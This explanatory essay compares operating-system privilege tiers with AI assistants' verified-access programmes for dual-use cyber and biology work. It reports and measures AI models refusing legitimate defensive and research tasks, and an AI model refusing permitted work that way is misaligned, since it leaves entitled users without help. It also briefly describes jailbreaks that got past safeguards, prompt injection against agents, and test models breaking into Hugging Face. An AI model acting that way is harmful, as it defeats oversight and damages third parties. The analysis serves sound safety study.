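# Privilege Tiers and Capability-Based Access for Dangerous AI Assistant Functions

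## What would it mean to give an AI assistant privilege levels?

In computing, a privilege level is a set of powers that a system gives to some users or programs and withholds from others. On a shared office computer, an ordinary employee can open her own files, while the administrator can open everybody's, install software and delete accounts. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have mostly not used such levels for dangerous requests. Under a policy of uniform refusal, their developers decide which types of request seem too risky to answer, and the assistant declines them no matter who asks or why. A developer could instead use any of three methods that operating systems have long used. It could check who people are and let the assistant do more for some of them, give an assistant that acts on a computer only the powers its task requires, or make the assistant wait for a deliberate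 human decision before a risky step.

Suppose a company hires a penetration tester to break into its computers before a criminal does. She asks an assistant to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to break in, for a flaw in the company's web server. A thief targeting the same server sends an identical request. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer can serve both honest and criminal ends. Refusing both senders denies the tester help with work she is authorized to do (over-refusal), while helping both gives the thief his exploit (under-refusal). The assistant can't tell the two senders apart from the wording, even if the tester adds that she has a contract, because the thief can claim the same.

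Anthropic, which develops Claude, classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use", along with penetration testing and much of the other work security professionals do when they imitate an attacker. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". But it chose to block such requests on its Claude Fable 5 model until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Any Claude user can still patch known flaws or look for new ones in their own source code, according to Anthropic, and vetted professionals can apply for its Red Team Access tier, which does cover exploits.

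An operating system would not search the request for signs of good character. It would look up who sent it.

### Accounts, lists and tickets

An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the software that runs all the other software on a machine. Its core, the kernel, controls the disk, memory and network, and other programs have to go through the kernel to use them. To read a file, for example, a program makes a request in a fixed form (a system call), which the kernel grants or denies depending on the account the program runs under. Unix systems, including Linux, traditionally divide running programs into two kinds. According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page, programs that run as the administrator, called root, bypass all the kernel's permission checks, while all other programs are fully checked.

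File access in Windows is an example of such a check. A user's programs have an access token, which records the user's identity and groups. Each file has an access-control list, whose entries allow or deny particular rights to particular users or groups. According to Microsoft, the system goes through the entries that match the token until it can grant or deny the request, or until no entries remain. Rights add up, so if one entry lets a group read the file and another lets a member of that group write to it, that member can do both.

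In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictured all such schemes as a wall around each object, with a door in it and a guard at the door. Where there is an access-control list, the guard holds a list of names. A capability turns this round. The visitor carries an unforgeable ticket that names the object, and the guard admits whoever presents it. This matters because a program that relies on its user's name usually gets ambient authority, everything the account's owner could do, whether the task needs it or not, whereas a capability token can hand it one file and nothing more. (Linux uses the word differently, for the pieces into which its developers divided root's power, and AI companies use it for what a model can do, which is better called model ability.)

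Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed the principle of least privilege, which says that every user and program should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage. A program without access to the payroll cannot corrupt it, even if the program has a bug or an attacker takes it over. Two of their other principles also bear on AI assistants. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object. "Fail-safe defaults" means that the system denies everything except what someone has expressly permitted. Denying by default makes mistakes easier to notice, because a missing permission tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while a missing prohibition tends to let in someone who should be kept out and may go unnoticed for a long time.

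Even under least privilege, administrators sometimes need an administrator's powers. They usually get them through elevation, which means deliberately switching on extra powers for a limited task. (Elevation is different from "privilege escalation", an attack in which an intruder seizes such powers.) On Linux the standard tool is sudo. A user types "sudo" in front of a command to give extra powers to that command rather than to the whole session. In Red Hat's example, sudo first checks a rule file to see whether the user may run the program. It then prompts for the user's own password, runs the program, and logs who ran which command and when.

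In practice sudo is a little laxer than that. According to Sudo's *A Short Introduction*, a correct password earns the user a ticket that lasts five minutes by default, and each further sudo command renews it, so users don't have to retype their password for every command. Microsoft designed a stricter arrangement for Windows 11, called administrator protection. Even an administrator works with ordinary rights until a task needs more. The administrator must then prove their identity, and Windows creates an administrator token for that one process and destroys it when the process ends. Microsoft listed the feature in an October 2025 update, then withdrew and deferred it. It also warned that some applications rely on always having administrator rights and might need changes. Software built with excessive privileges tends to break when they are removed, which is a reason to set privilege levels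 early.

### Refusals, classifiers and tool permissions

An assistant's limits can be set in several places, including the model itself. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, so the same network that would otherwise write the answer learns to refuse. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safe form of answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule bars the model from helping with a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking to be insulted for fun, and the model should generally comply.

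OpenAI labels its hard rules "root" and "system". Unlike Linux privileges, these labels rank instructions by where they come from (OpenAI, a developer, or a user), and no customer can log in as root, whatever their credentials.

Safeguard classifiers are models, separate from the assistant, that screen requests, outputs or actions and can block them. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work such as debugging. It also adds a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. As a result, the line between blocked and allowed requests does not match the class boundaries. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The other safeguards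 are monitoring after the fact and access controls.

Some AI companies already restrict some users more than others. Anthropic's safeguards plan from May 2025 allowed some users to work with models without safety classifiers restricting the output. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving a more cautious model, which refuses a broader range of cyber requests, to accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Both arrangements are access tiers, or levels of permitted use that depend on who is asking, although users do not apply for the second.

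The remaining limits apply to what an assistant can do rather than what it can write. Many assistants now work as AI agents, in which a language model runs tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. The model only produces text requesting a tool, such as "send this email". An ordinary program around it, the runtime, carries out the request and can therefore also refuse it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each add-on declare the permissions it needs and that the runtime enforce them at every call. A weather add-on, for example, should not be able to read private email. The paper examines four popular open-source agents and finds little of this in place. IronClaw, the one built mainly for security, had four coarse permissions. Much of the guidance in such agents consists of text files with instructions to be careful, which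 later text can lead the model to ignore.

### Where the comparison holds and where it slips

| | Operating system | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A login, ordinary or administrator | A customer account, in some fields with a verified tier |
| Resource | A named file, device or program | What the model knows and can write; the tools and data it can use |
| Permission check | The kernel compares the account with the resource's list | The model and its classifiers judge text; the runtime may check tool calls |
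| Elevation | sudo: one command, after a rule check and a password | A person approves an action; for knowledge, usually no equivalent |
| Log | Who ran which command, and when | Records of conversations and tool calls, which developers may monitor |

Pirch and colleagues draw up a different table, in which the model is the untrusted user, the runtime is the kernel and the tools are the system calls. They argue that the system has to stay safe even when the model misbehaves, because someone can deceive a language model just as they can trick an office worker into opening a bad attachment. This mapping suits an agent that might delete the wrong folder. It does not help with the penetration tester and the thief, because in that case the system has to guard the model from a user who may be untrustworthy.

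An assistant least resembles an operating system kernel in how it checks permissions. A kernel applies rules that settle an exact question, such as whether an account may write to a file, while an assistant has to interpret a request in English. "Write a test that shows whether my patch worked" may or may not be a request for an exploit, depending on details that never appear in the conversation. OpenAI concedes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer, so its permission check is a guess that will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI reports that on its own jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, an improvement on 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers are meant to catch some of the requests the model doesn't refuse, but a kernel that let through one forbidden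 request in twelve would be considered broken.

Refusal also has the wrong default under Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles. A general-purpose assistant answers everything except what its developer has taught it to decline, so it relies on a list of prohibitions, with all the weaknesses they saw in such lists. Anthropic's safety margin moves partway towards the safer default by blocking requests that don't look clearly safe, but it also blocks some honest users' work.

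Privilege levels are also hard to apply to a model because its knowledge isn't stored in separate files. An administrator can lock the payroll and leave the calendar open, but nobody can point to a part of a network that holds only the ability to write exploits. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes a way towards this kind of control, in which an operator could run a single model at several privilege levels, each changing which computations inside the model are reachable. The setting would have to be reversible, and precise enough to weaken some skills without dragging down all the others. If this worked, restricting a skill would no longer depend on the model refusing requests.

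All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context, the running text from which the model works. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in a web page, for example, and the model may follow it because it sits beside the user's own instructions. An operating system keeps each program's memory separate, but none of the four agents had an equivalent safeguard.

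### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous actions

Some dangerous functions produce harmful knowledge or artefacts, such as a working exploit. Others are harmful actions that an agent takes itself, such as deleting a database. Operating-system methods suit one kind much better than the other, although people tend to discuss the two together.

An AI agent has to call a tool to delete a database. The runtime can inspect each call and block it or hold it for approval, and whoever granted the permission can later withdraw it. But when an assistant writes an exploit, the user receives text that they can copy, sell or run from another machine, even after their account is closed. Saltzer and Schroeder called controlling information after its release "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but must not pass them on to a firm that compiles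 mailing lists. They wrote that computer systems that could enforce such a limit were rare and the mechanisms incomplete. Controlling dangerous knowledge therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to release it, and so on knowing who is asking.

The victims also differ. When an agent wipes a database by mistake, the loss usually falls on the person who gave it the job, so it makes sense to ask that person first. The thief's victim is not in the conversation, and the thief will say yes if asked to confirm. A confirmation step therefore guards against accidents and against software acting behind the user's back, but not against a user who means harm. Sudo also checks its rule file before running anything, rather than relying on the user's word.

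OpenAI similarly divides the risk from Astra into malicious people who use the model and unauthorised actions by the model. The two divisions do not match exactly, because a malicious person can also tell an agent to carry out the whole attack. If he runs that agent on his own computer, he controls the runtime and can switch off every permission check in it. Only the model's developer can then refuse, so the case belongs to the harder problem of knowledge.

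### Who may ask, what a program can reach, and when

Proposals for AI privilege levels tend to combine three ideas that a developer could adopt separately. With verified tiers, the developer checks a person or organisation and relaxes its safeguards for them in one field. Capability tokens limit what a particular agent can access while it works, regardless of who is using it. Explicit elevation keeps extra powers off until someone switches them on for a task.

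Each of these can be used without the others. An unvetted person can run a coding agent that holds a token for only one folder, and that limit makes them safer. OpenAI says that when its monitor pauses a suspicious task, users of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. This is elevation without a tier. A tier can also exist without elevation, though this is riskier than it looks. Suppose the penetration tester passes her check and the developer permanently relaxes her safeguards. They will then stay relaxed even when she is using the assistant to plan a holiday, and the assistant will write exploits for anyone who steals her password.

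## What do uniform refusals cost, and what do they protect?

The penetration tester and the thief send the same words, so a developer who can't tell them apart has to give both the same answer. The same problem arises in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work could look much like a request for help with a poison.

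Attackers who expect a refusal can also hide a harmful task by splitting it into ordinary questions that a student or researcher might ask, then combining the answers. The plan isn't evident from any single question, and an assistant that refused them all would turn away many people with honest reasons for asking.

### When it makes sense to refuse everyone

A short calculation shows why a developer might refuse a request that almost everyone makes for good reasons. Let B be the benefit of helping a legitimate user, H the harm of helping a malicious one, and p the probability that the sender is malicious. Count a refusal as zero. On average, helping produces a benefit of (1 − p)B and a harm of pH, so it is worthwhile only if (1 − p)B is larger than pH. Rearranged, the rule is to help only if

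p < B / (B + H)

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1 and H is 10,000, so the threshold is 1 in 10,001. If 1 asker in 1,000 is malicious, p is about ten times the threshold. Helping all 1,000 would produce 999 units of benefit and 10,000 of harm, so the developer refuses everyone, including the 999 who meant no harm. A check on who is asking could reverse the decision, but only if it cut the malicious share more than tenfold. If H were 100 instead, helping everyone would be the better choice, which is why assistants can reasonably answer many questions that some criminals also ask.

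H should include only the harm that the answer adds. If the thief can get the same exploit from another model, refusing him prevents very little. For example, in June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. This looks like a bad trade by the formula alone, but the US government had put export controls on the model after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic worked with the government on the fix.

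The export controls led to an extreme case of refusing everyone. They required Anthropic to keep out foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for all users for almost three weeks.

### Checking who is asking

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that assistants refuse dual-use requests by default and let users unlock particular kinds of knowledge by proving something about themselves that is hard to fake.

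The developer would first work with experts to sort sensitive topics into content categories by subject and risk. In biology, they could start from biosafety levels, which laboratories use to rank pathogens by danger. Because these levels cover whole organisms, the experts would have to break them down into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece is used for harmless or harmful purposes. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that this can work, since its schedules list precursor chemicals as well as the weapons themselves.

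Each category would then get its own verification requirement. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, require an identity check, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. Existing services could check identities for a one-time cost of under $2 per user. An identity check would mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, since it doesn't show that someone is trustworthy. A certificate is stronger evidence of trustworthiness, because its holder has had to show that they can handle dangerous material responsibly.

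As the assistant writes, the system would classify its output and compare the category with the user's credentials. Wybitul considers using separate models, an external classifier, or specialized modules inside one model. The response would depend on the risk and the confidence of the classification. If the output is classified as restricted with high confidence, the system could refuse at once and tell the user which verification would unlock the answer. In a borderline case, it might let the model finish, keep fuller logs, and run an extra safety review before the user sees the answer. The developer could also steer the model towards a safer answer, or tighten the limits on people who repeatedly break the rules.

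Wybitul's argument is strongest for over-refusal. A developer could require verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Honest users could then verify and get an answer, or decline and be no worse off. Safety would suffer only if attackers also passed the check, so the malicious share of verified users would have to be below the threshold.

Reducing under-refusal is harder, because the developer would have to put checks in front of answers that anyone can get today. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and cites for comparison an existing safeguard classifier that wrongly refuses around 0.5%. The estimate comes from a million anonymized conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained any of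 a list of word fragments such as "virus", "genom" and "neuro". That list is broad, so the figure may be too high for consumers, but the data exclude companies and laboratories that use the model through its programming interface, where biology may well be more common. The effect would also vary between users, since a virologist might need verification for most of a day's questions while most other users would never notice the system.

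The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul ran no experiment. Nobody had yet tested any of the three methods for sorting outputs into risk categories.

### Refused defenders

Some of the best data on over-refusal come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems while professionals try to break in. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from the contest, all of them legitimate defensive work. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers without practical detail as refusals. The rate was much higher for some essential jobs, reaching 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models never refused to help with reading logs.

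The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorized, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the statement from refused prompts, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7%, although some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Campbell and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that models learn to treat the claim as a warning sign because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. A developer has good reason to give little weight to a claim that anyone can make, but the perverse result here was that honest users were better off leaving out relevant information.

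The models in that study date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates in August 2026. In OpenAI's testing, the general GPT-5.6 Sol model answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 95% for a model trained to refuse less and available only to vetted defenders. Those requests included exploits and ways around logins, so whether a refusal was a mistake depends on who was asking.

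In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial models, but according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should let through, so the refusals look like errors by Anthropic's own standards.

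Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an opinion piece for Cisco's security research group Talos, says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face, however, says that working with AI let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model itself kept the attacker's data in house. The refusals probably did Hugging Face fairly little harm, but Bianco is right that most organizations don't have the expertise to change models in the middle of an attack.

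Bianco also argues that refusals barely affect attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Cisco sells security products, and Bianco offers no measurements, but the argument is sound for anything that open models already do well. It is weaker for abilities that only the best models have. For this reason, Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and is more willing to let it find the others.

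The benefit of helping defenders can be large. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, which gave some large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms that lacked access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional vulnerabilities. The comparison is imperfect because US firms may differ from Chinese and Russian ones in other ways that affect disclosure. The study also covers a small, selected group, so it is evidence that B is high for such firms, but not that Anthropic should have given the model to everyone.

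### Refused biologists

Protein designers increasingly use language models to run long chains of scientific software, and a refusal at any step can stop the whole chain. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three prompts from this field. Each set applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a protein that was either a toxin or from an organism under the strictest controls. Each model received each prompt five times.

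On average, the models refused 20.0% of the requests about harmless proteins, but the rate varied greatly from model to model. The last column below covers a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, which any careful model should refuse.

| Model | Refused: harmless protein | Refused: toxin or strictly controlled organism | Refused: plainly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
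| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Opus more than doubled its refusals of harmless work. This gained it nothing on this test, because the older version already refused everything in the two riskier columns. Grok 4.20 refused every plainly harmful request and very few harmless ones, so a developer doesn't have to accept heavy over-refusal to pass a test like this. However, the study didn't include attempts to trick the models. Anthropic says that blocking a wide margin of harmless requests also helps against jailbreaks, since a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier tends to unlock something harmless in that margin rather than something dangerous. RefusalBench would not measure that advantage.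 The middle column is also hard to score, because those prompts describe legitimate research, and an honest toxin researcher would count each refusal as a mistake.

The AI company Reflection measured both kinds of mistake in its Beam model across several categories of harm. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests on average and refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful ones. These figures can't be compared directly with RefusalBench's because they cover several turns of conversation, whereas RefusalBench used single prompts about proteins.

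In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries. Blocked queries went to a weaker Claude model, so users got a worse answer instead of none. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects, but they affected scientists much more than the average user. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

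Anthropic defended the broad block as a way to release the model weeks or months sooner, and by August it had reduced these biology diversions by about 85%. But Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists couldn't yet use it for research. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives. Part of that drop came from a rule change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Neither percentage shows what share of honest requests the safeguards still block.

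Checking identities would do little about some other refusals, because knowing who a user is doesn't tell the assistant whether the rule they want to get around is fair. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) gave 18 model configurations invented requests for help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. One might involve a workplace rule that the employer had changed retroactively. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even though they engaged with the user's reason for breaking the rule in more than half of cases. The study doesn't test requests for exploits or pathogens.

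### What refusing everyone protects

If a developer refuses everyone, a thief who steals a penetration tester's password still can't get an exploit, because her account can't produce one either. The developer also doesn't have to collect identity documents that tie real names to sensitive questions, a practice that Wybitul acknowledges would create risks of surveillance and leaks. Nobody has to decide which researchers deserve access, and a student in a country that issues no biosafety certificates gets the same answer as a professor at a famous university.

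Uniform refusals hurt defenders and biologists far more than people who never ask such questions, even though the rule is the same for everyone. But a tier would require the developer to make two uncertain judgments instead of one, because it would have to judge the person as well as the request.

Some requests have so little legitimate use that no tier could justify them. Anthropic prohibits ransomware and software that wipes data because they help attackers far more than defenders. Its access programme for security professionals keeps similar limits, and it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. If H stays at 10,000 but B falls to 0.001, again purely for illustration, the formula's threshold falls to about 1 in 10 million, so even a vetted group with only one malicious member in a million would be too risky to help. The boundary is not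 always clear, and Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as ways of evading detection.

The penetration tester's exploit is different, because honest professionals need exploits for their daily work. With B at 1 and H at 10,000, a developer should refuse to provide the exploit to the public if 1 asker in 1,000 is malicious, but should provide it to a vetted group if only 1 in 100,000 is.

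## How do the verified-access programmes for cybersecurity work?

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were running verified-access programmes for cybersecurity. Approved applicants get looser safeguards in that field only, so a penetration tester approved by Anthropic to write exploits is still subject to the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

### How the tiers developed

OpenAI began in February 2026 with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the need for it with a dual-use request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching the code or someone planning an attack. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals. Teams that needed more could ask to join an invite-only group with permissive models, versions that a developer trains to refuse less in one field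 and offers only to approved users. OpenAI also expected other developers to release many models with similar skills, some of them open-weight, and wanted its own to help defenders from the outset.

Anthropic was more cautious with its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April it gave the model only to a small group of organizations that secure the world's most critical software, through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the early access gave them time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which gave vetted applicants Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards.

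OpenAI meanwhile added tiers. In April it reserved a new permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for customers in the highest tiers, and in May it previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red customers. Anthropic replaced its single level with three tiers on October 6 and extended them to Mythos models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first to a small group of Red customers.

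The permissive models also became more skilled over these months. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing to do security work than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much better at it. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for skill as well. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports.

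OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who patched them.

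A thief who got into the top tier in May would mostly have gained a model that refuses less, but in November he would also have gained a better model. H in the earlier formula has therefore risen, so OpenAI can tolerate a smaller share of malicious members in that tier than it could in May.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic matches each tier to a kind of security job. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

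| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, imitating attackers, building offensive tools and exploits | Authorized attack tests on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
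| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification, and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of the team's or firm's record | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
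| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant sign-in, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

An API key is a secret string that a program sends to show which account it is using. Anyone who copies the key can use the account, so replacing it every week limits how long a stolen one is useful. Multi-factor sign-in requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A criminal can't use a fake login page to capture a phishing-resistant proof, such as one from a hardware key. Organizations themselves attest that they have these controls in place.

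From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. In Anthropic's Console, the website where developers manage their accounts, customers already have to turn off API keys before they can use the upper two tiers. Since introducing the three tiers, Anthropic has also added its newer Mythos 5.2 model to all of them.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, for example with a recognized certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must show its skill through professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report.

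An established testing firm needs only one item, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic can look up either, whereas much of an in-house team's work isn't public, so this requirement is less lenient than it looks next to the in-house list. A smaller firm with neither can still qualify if it has been in business for a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers, and can show recent client work.

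Suppose the penetration tester from the earlier example works for such a firm. Even if the firm has Red Team Access, she can't use it on her client's web server, because approval covers only an organization's own systems by default. The firm needs a second approval for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these requests in about a week. If she applied as an individual, she could get only Defense Access. That would let her confirm that a flaw is real, but its listed uses don't include exploit development.

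In every tier, Anthropic prohibits

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request that states a malicious intent.

The last rule will catch only careless criminals, since anyone can leave their intentions out of a request. The other rules are more useful because they concern what an attack does, which is often visible in the request. Anthropic also warns members that its safeguards will sometimes block work their tier allows.

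The seat limits also reduce the number of approved accounts that a thief could steal. If a Console customer with Red Team or Specialized Access exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their access until it is back within the limit. Every administrator counts as a seat.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI bases its tiers partly on the job and partly on the model. The next table shows how OpenAI described them in late November 2026.

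| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Secure code review, patching, general defence | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws, checking patches | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research |
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organizations | Organizations, apart from a few individuals with exceptional access |
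| Evidence | None | Identity checks; details of the applicant and the intended work | Separate approval with stronger verification |
| General models that refuse less | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The same four, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Specialist cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with its own approval; GPT-5.5-Cyber for existing users |
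| Account security | Ordinary sign-in | For individuals, a physical security key and a stricter sign-in mode | Controls that OpenAI sets up with each organization |

OpenAI's overview gives no seat limits or review times and is less specific than Anthropic about what evidence will suffice. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor probably favours well-known companies, but applicants can't easily know in advance how much it counts.

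An individual applying for Blue needs a paid plan and at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical key. The stricter sign-in mode disables passwords, as well as codes sent by email or text message. This makes an account harder to steal, but someone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may never get back in.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but not on Astra or any of the 6.1 and 6.2 models in the table. A malware analyst with Blue therefore has to choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to offer its advanced cyber work to a group of testers first and then through Blue. Shao reports that OpenAI was widening the tests to more organizations and individual researchers in early November. Ordinary Blue members were still waiting later that month. Anthropic, by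 contrast, includes Mythos models in even its lowest tier and limits members by the kind of work they may do.

Red has become harder to join. In August OpenAI offered it to approved individuals as well as organizations, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue. An organization in Red also needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber and must pass further security checks. If it uses the model through the API, for example, it has to list the network addresses it will send requests from. OpenAI told Johnson that the new safeguards also include more monitoring and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when someone requests high-risk behaviour.

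Counting the stricter setting that OpenAI keeps for users it flags as potentially high risk, there are at least four levels.

OpenAI's main prohibition applies to all of them and depends on authorization. It bans compromising computer systems, including through dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. A Red model can therefore write things that would be plainly criminal for someone without permission to use. For example, OpenAI's August announcement includes a request for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and reads the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Such cookies can let a thief into someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and the standard and Blue versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. A tester might need this tool to show a client what an intruder could take from a staff laptop. Whether using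 it counts as abuse depends on who owns the laptop and what they have agreed to, and the model can't verify either.

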